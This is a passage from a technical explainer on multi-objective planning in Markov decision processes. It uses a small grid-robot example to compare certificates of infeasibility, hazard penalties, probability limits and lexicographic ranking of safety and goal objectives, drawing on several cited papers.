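Multiplying the first inequality by 7/18 and adding the second gives

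0.3·y_e + 0.5·y_s ≥ 0.522.

But the balance equation, 0.6·y_e + y_s = 1, fixes the left-hand side at 0.5, so the requirements contradict each other. If we multiply the safety probability by 7/18 and add the goal probability, every mixture of the south and east policies scores 0.5, while meeting the thresholds requires at least 0.522.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a proof exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, state it as follows, apart from the choice of letters. For a matrix A and a vector b, exactly one of these systems has a solution:

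- Ax ≤ b, with x ≥ 0
- Aᵀu ≥ 0 and bᵀu < 0, with u ≥ 0.

The entries of u are the weights used to add the inequalities together. The two systems can't both have solutions, because that would give 0 ≤ uᵀAx ≤ uᵀb < 0. The lemma also states that one of them always has a solution, which is harder to prove.

#### Why every impossible pair has weights

The shape of the achievable set gives a more visual explanation. Let r be an impossible pair of thresholds and c the achievable pair closest to it. We can use the differences between them, w = r − c, as weights.

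Neither weight can be negative. If r required less safety than c provides, we could lower the safety value of c slightly, and the new pair would still be achievable but closer to r. The same argument applies to the goal.

No achievable pair can score higher than c with these weights. If one did, points near c on the line between c and that pair would be closer to r than c is. These points are achievable because the set of achievable pairs is convex, so c would not be the closest achievable pair to r. The pair r scores higher than c by the square of the distance between them, so the weights separate r from every achievable pair.

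For the thresholds (0.7, 0.25), the closest achievable pair is about (0.6925, 0.2307). These values are below the thresholds by 0.0075 and 0.0193, which have the same ratio as 7/18 and 1.

If each threshold is possible alone, both weights must be positive, because a weight of 0 on the goal would mean that the safety threshold is impossible by itself. Forejt and colleagues give an example with two targets and two deterministic policies, which reach the targets with probabilities (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). Both pairs add up to 1, so equal weights show that the thresholds (0.4, 0.7), which add up to 1.1, cannot be met together, although each can be met alone.

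#### Covering every policy

Trying many policies cannot replace such a proof, even if the planner tries every memoryless one. On the grid with "stay", suppose the thresholds are (0.95, 0.07). A memoryless robot that always stays never reaches the goal. One that has any positive probability of leaving s0 at each step eventually leaves with probability 1, so its safety probability is at most 0.9. All memoryless policies therefore fail. But a robot that tosses a coin once, and then either stays forever or follows the south policy, achieves (0.95, 0.075).

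Omidi and colleagues prove that, at the same required safety level, a time-dependent policy can have a higher goal probability than any memoryless policy, by a margin arbitrarily close to 1.

A proof by weights avoids this mistake because a weighted sum is a single objective, and its maximum covers policies with chance and memory too. To make the maximum easy to check, a program can assign a number to each state of the product MDP, which also records whether the robot has entered the hazard. For the weights 7/18 and 1, suitable numbers are:

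| State | Number |
|---|---|
| s0, or s1 | 0.5 |
| s2 or s3, no hazard so far | 7/18 |
| s4 or s5, no hazard so far | 25/18 |
| s4 or s5, after the hazard | 1 |
| s2 or s3, after the hazard | 0 |

A checker has to confirm that no action raises the number on average, and that a run never scores more than the number assigned to the end component where it settles. The numbers above meet both conditions because they are the values from the last round of the weighted search, divided by 0.72. Since every run starts at 0.5, no policy can score above 0.5 on average.

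Baier and colleagues recommend such certificates because model checkers can have bugs. With a certificate, someone can check the result by comparing numbers instead of computing a policy's probabilities. The weighted search of Forejt and colleagues already produces most of the certificate when it rejects a pair of thresholds. When it finds that the thresholds are achievable, it needs some extra computation to produce one, as Baier and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper.

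### The goal must be repeated forever

A robot that survives each lap of a patrol with probability 0.99 survives 100 laps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and 1,000 laps with probability of about 0.00004. For any constant, nonzero risk per lap, the probability of survival approaches 0 as the number of laps grows.

If the risk per lap shrinks quickly enough, the probability of surviving forever can be positive. For example, it is about 0.98 if the risk is 0.01 on the first lap, 0.01/4 on the second, 0.01/9 on the third and so on. But a finite MDP has only finitely many actions, so it has a smallest positive risk. If every lap requires at least one risky action, the risk per lap can't fall below that minimum.

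In general, G ¬hazard and GF goal can hold together with positive probability exactly when the agent can reach, without entering a hazard, an end component that contains the goal and no hazard. Such a component is necessary because every run settles in an end component with probability 1, so a safe run that keeps returning to the goal must settle in one of this kind, except with probability 0. It is sufficient because the agent can satisfy both requirements with probability 1 once it is inside. Etessami and colleagues use both directions of this argument for any set of LTL formulas.

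On the original grid, s4 and s5 form a suitable component. Suppose instead that a robot going west from s5 has a 0.01 probability of passing through a second hazard before it returns to s4. A robot that starts in s4 and has to reach goal1 only once still has no conflict. It can go east to s5 and then keep going north until it ends up in the trap s2, and it stays safe and reaches goal1 with probability 1.

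If it has to keep returning to goal1 forever, it must choose between patrolling forever, which gives (0, 1), and going into a trap before meeting the hazard, which gives (1, 0). Choosing randomly between the two can achieve any pair on the line between (0, 1) and (1, 0), but nothing beyond it. Deleting the hazard states wouldn't reveal this problem, because the loop between s4 and s5 would remain on the map. A run that follows the loop forever without an accident is possible, but its probability is 0.

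For longer lists of formulas, Baier and colleagues provide certificates that no end component satisfies every formula. They first keep only the states that the formulas allow a run to visit forever. They then divide these states into the largest end components and show that each lacks a state that some formula requires. The certificates can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. Short certificates for every case are unlikely to exist, because deciding whether an end component satisfies every formula is NP-complete.

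A designer can make safety and the goal compatible by limiting the patrol to a finite number of laps. With a risk of 0.01 per lap, the robot can complete 10 laps with a safety probability of at least 0.9. To achieve the same probability over 100 laps, the risk per lap must be at most about 0.00105.

#### Systems with continuous positions

The same condition appears in systems with infinitely many states. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study systems with random disturbances. Their theorem assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded, and that the disturbances can come close to any value in a known range. Under these assumptions, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some state exactly when the safe set contains a region that the system, once inside, never leaves,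 whatever the disturbances.

For example, suppose an object on a line moves halfway towards 0 in each step and then receives a random push between −1 and 1. If the safe set runs from −2 to 2, an object that starts in it stays there forever, because even from 2 it can get no further than 1 + 1 = 2. But if the safe set runs only from −1.5 to 1.5, the object eventually leaves it with probability 1. The object cannot be sure to stay in any part of this smaller set, because from the part's highest point M, a push of 1 takes it to M/2 + 1, which is higher than M whenever M is below 2.

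The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) gives a corresponding condition for systems with a controller. It requires a region where some policy can keep the system. According to *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023), if the system never leaves such a region, its probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching the region while still safe. The joint probability of 0.1 on the grid arises in the same way.

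Wu and colleagues use this to certify permanent safety from a limited number of measurements. Finding a region that the system never leaves requires only the system's equations and the range of the disturbances, not their probabilities. The measurements are needed only to show that the system is likely enough to reach the region within a fixed time.

The probability of staying safe forever is also sensitive to tiny errors in a model. If a planner treats a risk of 0.0001 per lap as 0, it will calculate a safety probability of 1 for an endless patrol whose true safety probability is 0. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) warns more generally that a bound on the error in one step can't always be extended to infinitely many steps.

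### What two probabilities reveal about single runs

A planner that knows only a policy's safety probability p and goal probability q can still limit the joint probability j. The sum p + q counts the runs that achieve both twice, so the probability that a run achieves at least one is p + q − j. This can't exceed 1, so j is at least p + q − 1. The joint probability also can't exceed either p or q. Therefore

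max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, q).

The table compares these bounds with the actual joint probabilities for GF goal1.

| Policy | Safety | Goal | Lower bound | Joint probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South policy | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Randomised policy for a safety threshold of 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.228 | 0 | 0.078 | 0.228 |
| East policy | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South policy if the slip to s4 leads to s3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

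If no run achieves both safety and the goal, p + q is at most 1 under every policy. A planner that finds that every path to the goal crosses the hazard can therefore reject thresholds such as (0.6, 0.5) without solving a linear program. This is a proof by weights with both weights equal to 1. In the example by Baier and colleagues, an agent can't both keep returning to a state and leave it for good, and the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 add up to exactly 1.

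If a policy's probability of staying safe and its probability of reaching the goal add up to more than 1, some runs must do both. The south policy's probabilities add up to 1.05, so at least 5% of its runs are both safe and successful. Some runs can also do both when the sum is below 1. The randomised policy's probabilities add up to 0.928, and about 8% of its runs are both safe and successful.

The lower bound also lets a designer guarantee a joint probability by setting separate requirements for safety and the goal. If each has a probability of at least 0.99, the probability of achieving both is at least 0.98, however the two depend on each other. This works well only when both probabilities are high. On the grid, the two probabilities sum to at most 1.05 under any policy, so the highest joint probability that separate thresholds can guarantee is 0.05, half of what the south policy achieves.

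## What happens when a hazard is given a price or a limit?

Every mixture of the south and east policies lies on the grid's Pareto curve, so a designer who has computed the curve still has to choose a point on it. The designer can put a price on entering the hazard or limit the probability of entering it.

### A price on the hazard

The usual way to set a price is to add the two probabilities, with a weight w on safety:

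score = w · safety + goal.

This has the same effect as giving the robot 1 point for reaching goal1 and subtracting w points for entering the hazard, because the two expected totals always differ by w. If w is 0.25, one more success makes up for as many as four more visits to the hazard.

The south policy scores 0.9w + 0.15 and the east policy scores 0.5, so they tie at a price of w = 0.35/0.9 = 7/18 ≈ 0.389. The east policy is best below this price and the south policy is best above it. Raising the price from 0.38 to 0.40 moves the result directly from (0, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.15). A compromise such as (0.7, 0.228) also scores 0.5 at the tie, but at any other price one of the two policies scores higher.

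If the robot can also stay in s0, there is another tie at w = 1.5. Above that price the robot never moves, so a designer who sets a very high price as a precaution may end up with a robot that does nothing.

### A limit on the hazard

In a constrained MDP, the planner maximizes the expected total of one reward while keeping the totals of other rewards at or above given thresholds. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) credits a book by Altman with several of the main results, including that the best policy may have to choose actions at random and that a linear program can find it. A limit on a probability is also called a chance constraint, which Charnes and Cooper introduced in 1959.

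On the grid, relaxing the required safety probability from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the best goal probability by 0.0389, from 0.2278 to 0.2667. The gain per unit of safety probability given up, 7/18, is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier and equals the price at which the two policies tie.

To see why, suppose that the planner drops the limit of 0.7 and maximizes

goal + λ · (safety − 0.7)

for some λ of at least 0. Any policy that meets the limit scores at least its goal probability, so the highest score of all policies is an upper bound on what is possible within the limit. The bound is 0.36 for λ = 0.2 and 0.27 for λ = 0.6. It is lowest for λ = 7/18, where it is 0.228, exactly the best goal probability within the limit. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that the lowest bound and the constrained optimum also agree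 for constrained MDPs in general.

### Where prices and limits stop matching

Each limit that the robot can meet has a matching price, but the price doesn't determine the policy.

| Required safety | Matching price | Optimal policies at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 7/18 | east policy (at 7/18, also every mixture) |
| between 0 and 0.9 | exactly 7/18 | south policy, east policy and every mixture |
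| 0.9 | 7/18 or more | south policy (at 7/18, also every mixture) |
| above 0.9 | none | – |

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why solving an ordinary MDP with the right multiplier can fail to solve the constrained problem. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, which the planner may return even if every policy that solves the constrained problem is randomized. The post compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option with probability 1/3, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, all mixtures on the grid have the same score when λ is 7/18, but only a policy with a safety probability of exactly 0.7 would keep its score if λ changed.

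Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which the right weights don't rule out any policy. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much time as possible in the area between them. It can do this by choosing each of its two moves with probability 1/2. But if time at both sites has a weight below 1, the best policy spends half of the time in the middle, which leaves too little for the sites. If one site's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy is optimal.

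One solution is to keep adjusting the prices while the agent acts. A price rises when the agent falls short of a requirement and drops when the agent exceeds it, and the agent always follows a policy that is best at the current prices. This provably makes the agent's long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1, and keeps the loss in the main objective small if the adjustments are small.

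A simplified version works on the grid if the robot repeats its mission many times. Suppose the required safety probability is 0.7 and that after each mission the price changes by a tenth of the gap between 0.7 and the safety probability of the policy just used. The south policy lowers the price by 0.02 and the east policy raises it by 0.07. The price ends up moving around 7/18, with seven south missions for every two east missions, so the average safety probability is 7/9 × 0.9 = 0.7. But each mission still uses one of the two extreme policies, and if the adjustments stop, the robot keeps using one of them.

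If the planner isn't allowed to randomize, some limits have no matching price. Suppose that a third action in s0 gives (0.5, 0.25), and that the robot must always take the same action there. With a required safety probability of 0.5, the third action is the best choice. No value of w makes the weighted sum favor it, because w would have to be at least 0.5 to beat the east policy and at most 0.25 to beat the south policy.

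### Tuning a penalty in practice

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that deep learning has a similar problem. In one of its examples, the task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε. If a penalty on sin x replaces the limit, the best x depends on the penalty's weight. With a weight below 1, the best x is π/2, which breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, the best x is 0, where cos x is highest. The correct solution, arcsin ε, is not optimal for any weight.

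They also tested how hard it is to find a good penalty when one may exist. A classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Of 20 penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, 14 left the average at 54% or less and six pushed it to 75% or more. They then let the multiplier adjust during training, with the same 20 values as step sizes, and 15 of them worked. Accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. In another task, a search for the right penalty took seven full training runs.

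*Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) compares a fixed penalty with a sequential penalty method on a network that must classify handwritten digits and also reconstruct them accurately enough. Several settings of the sequential method gave good accuracy and satisfied a large share of the constraints.

A planner can also add the cost incurred so far to the state and penalize exactly the runs that exceed a limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) gives a penalty threshold above which every optimal policy meets the original limit on expected cost. But a policy that meets the limit need not be the best one that does. On the grid, any price above 7/18 makes the planner choose the south policy, which has a safety probability of 0.9, even if the designer requires only 0.7.

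### Planning with a bound on failure

In *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, Goldman and Boddy (1994) look for plans that succeed with probability at least 1 − ε. They accept that maximizing expected utility is right in principle, but note that engineers of risky systems often find it infeasible or undesirable to specify utilities, so they set a bound on the probability of failure instead. The bound also saves work, because the planner can leave out unlikely branches.

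To check such a bound, the planner has to account for how failures depend on each other. In Goldman and Boddy's example, a skier can drive to either of two resorts, and there is a blizzard with probability 0.1. Each road is open with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so its overall probability of being open is 0.909. The skier plans to try the second road if the first is blocked. If the planner treated the roads as independent, it would calculate a success probability of 0.992. But a blizzard can block both, so the actual probability is 0.919. With ε = 0.05, assuming independence would lead the planner to wrongly accept this plan.

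*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) limits the probability of failing to reach a goal while minimizing the expected cost. The standard version of the problem assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty, which dead ends can make impossible. Planners can assign a finite penalty to dead ends, but Otsubo notes that it is unclear how the penalty affects the failure probability. They can also consider only the policies with the lowest failure probability, but these may be too cautious. Otsubo instead minimizes the cost among all policies whose failure probability is at most ε, and finds that the best policy is a random choice among deterministic ones.

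In Otsubo's experiment, a robot steers around two obstacles with ε = 0.05. Over 100,000 simulated runs, the two policies performed as follows:

| Policy | Average cost of a successful run | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest failure probability | 19.34 | 9 |
| Failure probability of at most 0.05 | 16.10 | 3,014 |

The cautious policy usually takes a long detour. The other policy saves 3.24 units of cost per successful run but raises the collision rate by 0.03, so on average there is one more collision for every 108 units saved. A designer who sets the limit may never have considered this implicit price.

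The collision rate of 3% is well below the limit of 5%, partly because the algorithm replaces the failure probability with a slightly higher value that is easier to compute. With the discount factor of 0.999 used here, that value is about 1.6 percentage points higher for a successful trip of 16 steps.

Otsubo also tested a version that includes the cost of failed runs. The robot hit the outer wall 250 times when each step after the collision had a cost of 1, and never when the cost was 100. A limit on the total failure probability counts all collisions equally, so a designer who considers some worse than others must also assign costs to them or set a separate limit for each kind.

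### What a single reward can express

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that maximizing the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. If so, a designer should be able to replace any limit with a suitable reward.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a task as a ranking of all policies. A Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, expresses the task if ranking the policies by their expected discounted total reward gives the same order. They prove that if the task's ranking depends only on the expected totals J1, …, Jk of several rewards R1, …, Rk, and any single Markovian reward expresses the task, then some weighted sum w1R1 + … + wkRk does too.

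They apply this to a limit c on J1. Policies that meet the limit rank above those that don't. Among policies that meet it, a higher J2 is better, and among the others, a higher J1 is better. No single Markovian reward expresses this ranking unless one of three conditions holds:

- R1 and R2 rank all policies in the same way.
- J1 is at most c for every policy.
- J1 is at least c for every policy.

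The second condition is reliable only if J1 is strictly below c for every policy. For example, with a required safety probability of 0.9 on the grid, J1 never exceeds the limit, but some policies reach it exactly. The ranking then places the south policy above an equally safe policy that never reaches the goal. A reward for safety alone cannot rank one above the other.

On the grid, no single reward can rank policies the way a safety limit of 0.7 does. As the mixture shifts from the east policy to the south policy, its ranking rises until the safety probability reaches 0.7 and then falls, because further safety only lowers the chance of success. But the expected total of any reward changes at a constant rate as the mixture changes, so it cannot rise and then fall, even if the reward depends on everything the robot has done. A joint requirement is easier to express because each run either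 satisfies it or doesn't, so a reward that depends on whether the robot has entered the hazard can represent the probability of meeting the requirement.

One objection is that a designer needs only the best policy, not a complete ranking. Skalse and Abate agree that a Markovian reward can make any deterministic memoryless policy optimal, but it can never make a randomized policy the only optimum, because if two actions are equally good in a state, so is every way of choosing between them. They add that planners often can't find the optimum in complex environments, so the ranking of the other policies matters too.

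The grid supports their second point. At a price of 0.4, the south policy scores 0.51 and the east policy, which is never safe, scores 0.50. A planner that stops within 2% of the optimum may therefore return the east policy. At a price of 5, the south policy scores 4.65 and an equally safe policy scores 4.50, so a planner that stops within 4% of the optimum may return the latter, which never reaches the goal.

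In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of runs. For each definition, they find tasks that no Markovian reward can express. In one example, an agent has two actions in each of two states, and every deterministic policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any Markovian reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable one optimal. They also provide polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

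*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) aims to state exactly what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold. As Skalse and Abate summarize it, the paper adds an axiom to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory. Under the original axioms, a random choice between two options can never be better than both. The limit of 0.7 violates this, because under it the mixture with (0.7, 0.228) ranks above both the south and the east policy. A supporter of the hypothesis could therefore call the limit irrational, but a designer who has promised that 70% of robots will stay safe has a clear reason to prefer the mixture.

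### Choosing between a price and a limit

A price sets how much danger an extra success is worth, while a limit sets how much danger is acceptable. The same price can therefore produce different levels of safety on different terrain. The south and east policies tie at a price of 7/18 on the original terrain, but at 1/18 with the transition probabilities from PRISM's tutorial. At a price of 0.2, the robot would go east on the original terrain and never be safe, but it would go south on the tutorial's terrain and be safe with probability 0.9. A designer who wants a particular level of safety would have to find a new price for each map, whereas a required safety probability of 0.7 means the same on both.

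However, a planner with a limit may accept a lot of danger for very little gain. On the tutorial's terrain, lowering the safety probability from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the goal probability only from 0.45 to 0.461. Each additional success comes with 18 more visits to the hazard, compared with fewer than three on the original terrain. The planner makes this trade because a plan that only just meets the limit counts as fully acceptable.

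A common price can also help distribute risk. Suppose half a fleet works on each terrain and the average safety probability has to be 0.7. If each half has its own limit of 0.7, the average goal probability is 0.344. If the robots on the tutorial's terrain always go south, those on the original terrain need a safety probability of only 0.5. The average goal probability then rises to 0.378 without increasing total visits to the hazard. But the robots on the original terrain bear the extra risk, so a designer who has to protect both groups equally would keep separate limits.

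A planner with a finite price on the hazard always returns a policy, but no policy on the original grid meets a required safety probability of 0.95. The limit can be an advantage here because it makes this shortfall obvious. With a high price, the planner would return the south policy, and the designer might not notice that it falls short of 0.95. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing during training is often a sign that the model cannot meet the limit.

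They also argue that limits make it easier to hold designers accountable, because others can check whether a model meets a stated limit and can see if the designer relaxes it. Lowering a penalty can relax the requirement just as much but look like routine tuning. They recommend limits for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for preferences without a clear threshold.

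## What happens when safety and the goal are strictly ranked?

A designer may have no good way to choose a penalty for the hazard or a limit on its probability. A strict ranking, also called a lexicographic order, only requires the designer to decide whether safety or the goal comes first. If safety comes first, the planner finds the highest possible probability of staying safe and uses the goal only to choose among the policies that achieve it.

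On the grid, ranking safety first gives the south policy (0.9, 0.15), and ranking the goal first gives the east policy (0, 0.5). A ranking never produces a compromise such as (0.7, 0.228). The second objective breaks ties on the first. For example, the policy of going south in s0 but east in s1 is as safe as the south policy, but it loses under the safety-first ranking because its goal probability is lower.

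### Solving one objective at a time

*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for any ranked list of objectives, each of which is to reach or avoid certain states. The algorithm solves the first objective, deletes every action that is not optimal for it, solves the second objective with the remaining actions, and so on. It works for models in which an opponent makes some of the choices, and for MDPs, which are the special case with no opponent.

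On the grid, going south from s0 has a safety value of 0.9. Going east once before turning south lowers this to 0.36, so a planner that ranks safety first deletes east in s0. It deletes no other actions, because only the choice in s0 affects safety. The highest goal probability with the remaining actions is 0.15.

With the goal first, the same method can fail. Suppose s0 also has the action "stay". The best goal probability from s0 is 0.5, and a robot that stays is still in a state with a value of 0.5, so "stay" counts as optimal, as does east. The planner deletes south, which has a value of only 0.15. If it then maximizes safety, the robot stays in s0 forever. The result is (1, 0), so the robot never reaches the goal even though the goal was ranked first.

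Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* that this cannot happen when safety comes first, because every policy that uses only safety-optimal actions is as safe as possible. To see why, let V be the highest probability of staying safe from the robot's current situation, so that V is 0 once the robot has entered the hazard. Safety-optimal actions keep the average of V at its starting value, which is 0.9 on the grid. V is at most 1 for runs that are still safe and 0 for all others, so at least 90% of runs must still be safe after any number of steps.

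For the goal, the inequality is reversed. The average value stays at 0.5, but it may come entirely from runs that still have a good chance of reaching the goal and never reach it.

### Making sure the agent tries

Chatterjee and colleagues repair the method by requiring the policy to reach, with probability 1, a state where the agent can do nothing more to achieve the more important goal. With one such goal, these are the goal states and the states from which the remaining actions can't lead to it. On the grid with "stay", this requirement rules out staying forever, so the robot goes east.

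To choose among the policies that do this, the algorithm weights each of these final states by the highest safety probability achievable from it. It then maximizes the average weight of the final state the agent reaches. In the paper's example, two actions each reach the goal with probability 1/2, and a third leads back to an earlier state. The first action always violates the safety requirement, so its average weight is 0. The second has an average weight of 1/4. Going back forever would be completely safe, but the agent would never reach a final state, so the average weight would be 0. The algorithm therefore chooses the second action.

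The resulting policy needs no random choices. For n objectives, it needs only n bits of memory to record which ones the agent has already achieved or violated. The agent need not pursue objectives in order of importance. In another example, it should visit the less important of two targets first, because an opponent can hold the agent forever at the more important one.

In a game with an opponent, a fixed number of ranked objectives has the same known complexity as a single objective. The problem is in both NP and coNP, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. In an MDP, which has no opponent, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for the pairs of objectives that Busatto-Gaston and colleagues study. With an unlimited number of objectives, it is PSPACE-hard even in an MDP, because it includes deciding whether an agent can visit n targets with probability 1.

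Chatterjee and colleagues implemented the algorithm in PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM for models with several players. The table compares its running time with the time needed to solve each objective separately. The last column gives the average number of actions per state before and after the planner solves the first objective.

| Task | Ranking | States | Ranked | Separate | Actions per state |
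|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a road network | avoid an accident, reach the destination | 502 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 1.56 → 1.07 |
| Robot in a burning building | save a person, avoid damage to the robot | 400,000 | 548 s | 435 s | 2.52 → 1.01 |
| Intruder in a guarded area | avoid the observer, leave, find an item | 1,436,404 | 281 s | 172 s | 2.13 → 1.51 |

Ranking the objectives adds little to the running time. But in the first two tasks, the car and the robot do whatever is best for the first objective, and the second affects their choices only in the few cases where options tie on the first.

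The algorithm also depends on detecting ties between actions. The implementation uses value iteration, which stops when values change by less than 10⁻⁸ per round, so it can't compute the exact values, as the authors note. An error too small to matter for a weighted sum could make the algorithm delete an action that is tied for best.

### Ties on a frozen lake

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show that when several policies are equally likely to reach the goal, it can matter a lot which one the planner picks. In the Frozen Lake problem, a robot crosses slippery ice to reach a target. It may slip sideways when it tries to move, and if it falls into a hole, it is stuck for good. Many policies can share the highest possible probability of reaching the target, and a planner that maximizes only this probability may return any of them.

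On one grid, Storm's policy took 345 steps on average in the runs that reached the target, while another policy with the same success probability took 34. Storm's policy made the robot wander around a 6×3 area on the left until it slipped out. The shortest path had 10 steps, but it led past a hole. There, the faster policy made the robot keep moving up and coming back until it slipped to the right, which avoided the hole with certainty.

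When the comparison was repeated on 100 random 10×10 layouts, Storm's policy took at least twice as many steps as the other policy in nine out of ten layouts, at least ten times as many in 69% and at least a thousand times as many in 23%. In one layout with a success probability of 0.91, Storm's policy averaged 149,358 steps and the other averaged 13.

The faster policies come from a ranking with the probability of success first and the number of steps second. After deleting the non-optimal actions, the planner changes the remaining probabilities so that they describe only successful runs. If V(s) is the best probability of success from s, the new probability of moving from s to s′ is

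δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′) / V(s).

On the 3×2 grid, going south from s1 originally leads to s4 or the trap s2 with probability 0.5 each. Since V is 0.5 in s1, 1 in s4 and 0 in s2, the new probabilities are 1 for s4 and 0 for s2. Going east from s0 still succeeds with probability 0.6, because V is 0.5 in both s0 and s1. A successful robot therefore needs 1/0.6 + 1 + 1 ≈ 3.7 moves on average to reach goal1.

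This also prevents the robot from staying in s0 forever. In the changed model, a policy reaches the target with probability 1 exactly when it is optimal in the original model. A policy that may loop forever has an infinite expected number of steps, so the second stage never selects it.

### Dead ends and the cost of failure

Dead ends cause similar trouble in the stochastic shortest path problem, where the planner minimizes the expected cost of reaching a goal. If every policy may reach a dead end and costs keep accumulating there, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so the planner can't rank them by expected cost.

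Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, distinguish three cases:

| Dead ends | Penalty for failure | What the planner optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| avoidable from the start | none needed | lowest expected cost |
| unavoidable | finite | lowest expected cost, including the penalty |
| unavoidable | infinite | highest goal probability, then lowest cost of successful runs |

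On the grid, the first case applies to a robot that starts in s4, because it can avoid the traps. A robot that starts in s0 can't avoid them, so one of the other two cases applies.

An example of the second case is a traveler who has bought an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive on time, but a cheap flight with a connection may be the better choice, because missing the concert costs no more than the ticket. An example of the third case is an expedition to Mount Everest, where the climbers may die if they fail.

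A finite penalty for dead ends can make a state look worse than a dead end even when the goal is still reachable from it. Suppose the penalty is 100 and a state's only action has a cost of 1.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The state's expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the penalty. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and take the penalty wherever continuing would have a higher expected cost.

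The penalty also controls the goal probability only indirectly. In another example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while a second costs 1 and reaches it half the time. With a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner may choose either.

In the third case, the goal ranks first. If every step costs 1, this is the Frozen Lake problem, which Kolobov and colleagues had already solved by changing the probabilities in the same way. Here, though, the failure to avoid is a dead end rather than a hazard. On the 3×2 grid, the robot would go east through s1, since it can still reach the goal from there. If entering s1 ended the run, as a crash would, the robot would go south under the same ranking.

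#### Counting the cost of failed runs

When several policies are equally likely to reach the goal, a planner has to decide whether the cost of failed runs matters. In *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017) look for the lowest expected cost among the policies most likely to succeed, counting the cost of a failed run up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. A linear program can find such a policy by fixing the probability of reaching the goal at its maximum.

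Suppose a drone can take two routes, each crossing a storm where it is lost with probability 0.5. On the first route, the storm comes after 1 unit of cost, and a drone that survives needs another 9 to finish. On the second, the storm comes at the end, after 8 units.

| Route | Goal probability | Cost if successful | Cost if lost | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early storm | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
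| Late storm | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If cost means how long people wait for a delivery, it makes sense to count only successful runs, and the late storm is better. If cost means fuel, it makes sense to count all runs, and the early storm is better because the lost drones waste less.

Kolobov and colleagues state that, above some finite penalty, the second and third cases have the same optimal policies. This is true for the goal probability, but the drone example shows that it can be false for the cost. A penalty D adds 0.5 · D to the average cost of both routes, so the planner with a finite penalty chooses the early storm however large D is, while the planner that counts only successful runs chooses the late storm. This difference did not appear in the experiments by Kolobov and colleagues, where a penalty of 500 gave policies that were optimal in both senses on all 21 test problems, and the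 planner with the finite penalty found them at least ten times faster.

When policies differ in their probability of reaching the goal, minimizing average cost can favor a policy that fails often, because early failures lower the average. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, compare a safe policy that always succeeds at a cost of 20 with a risky one that succeeds with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25. When the risky policy fails, it does so early, at a cost of 5. With a penalty of 10 for failing, its average cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19. This is below 20, so the planner prefers the risky policy, although it succeeds less often and has a higher cost when it does succeed. A planner that ranks goal probability above cost chooses the safe policy.

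### The case for ranking and its main problem

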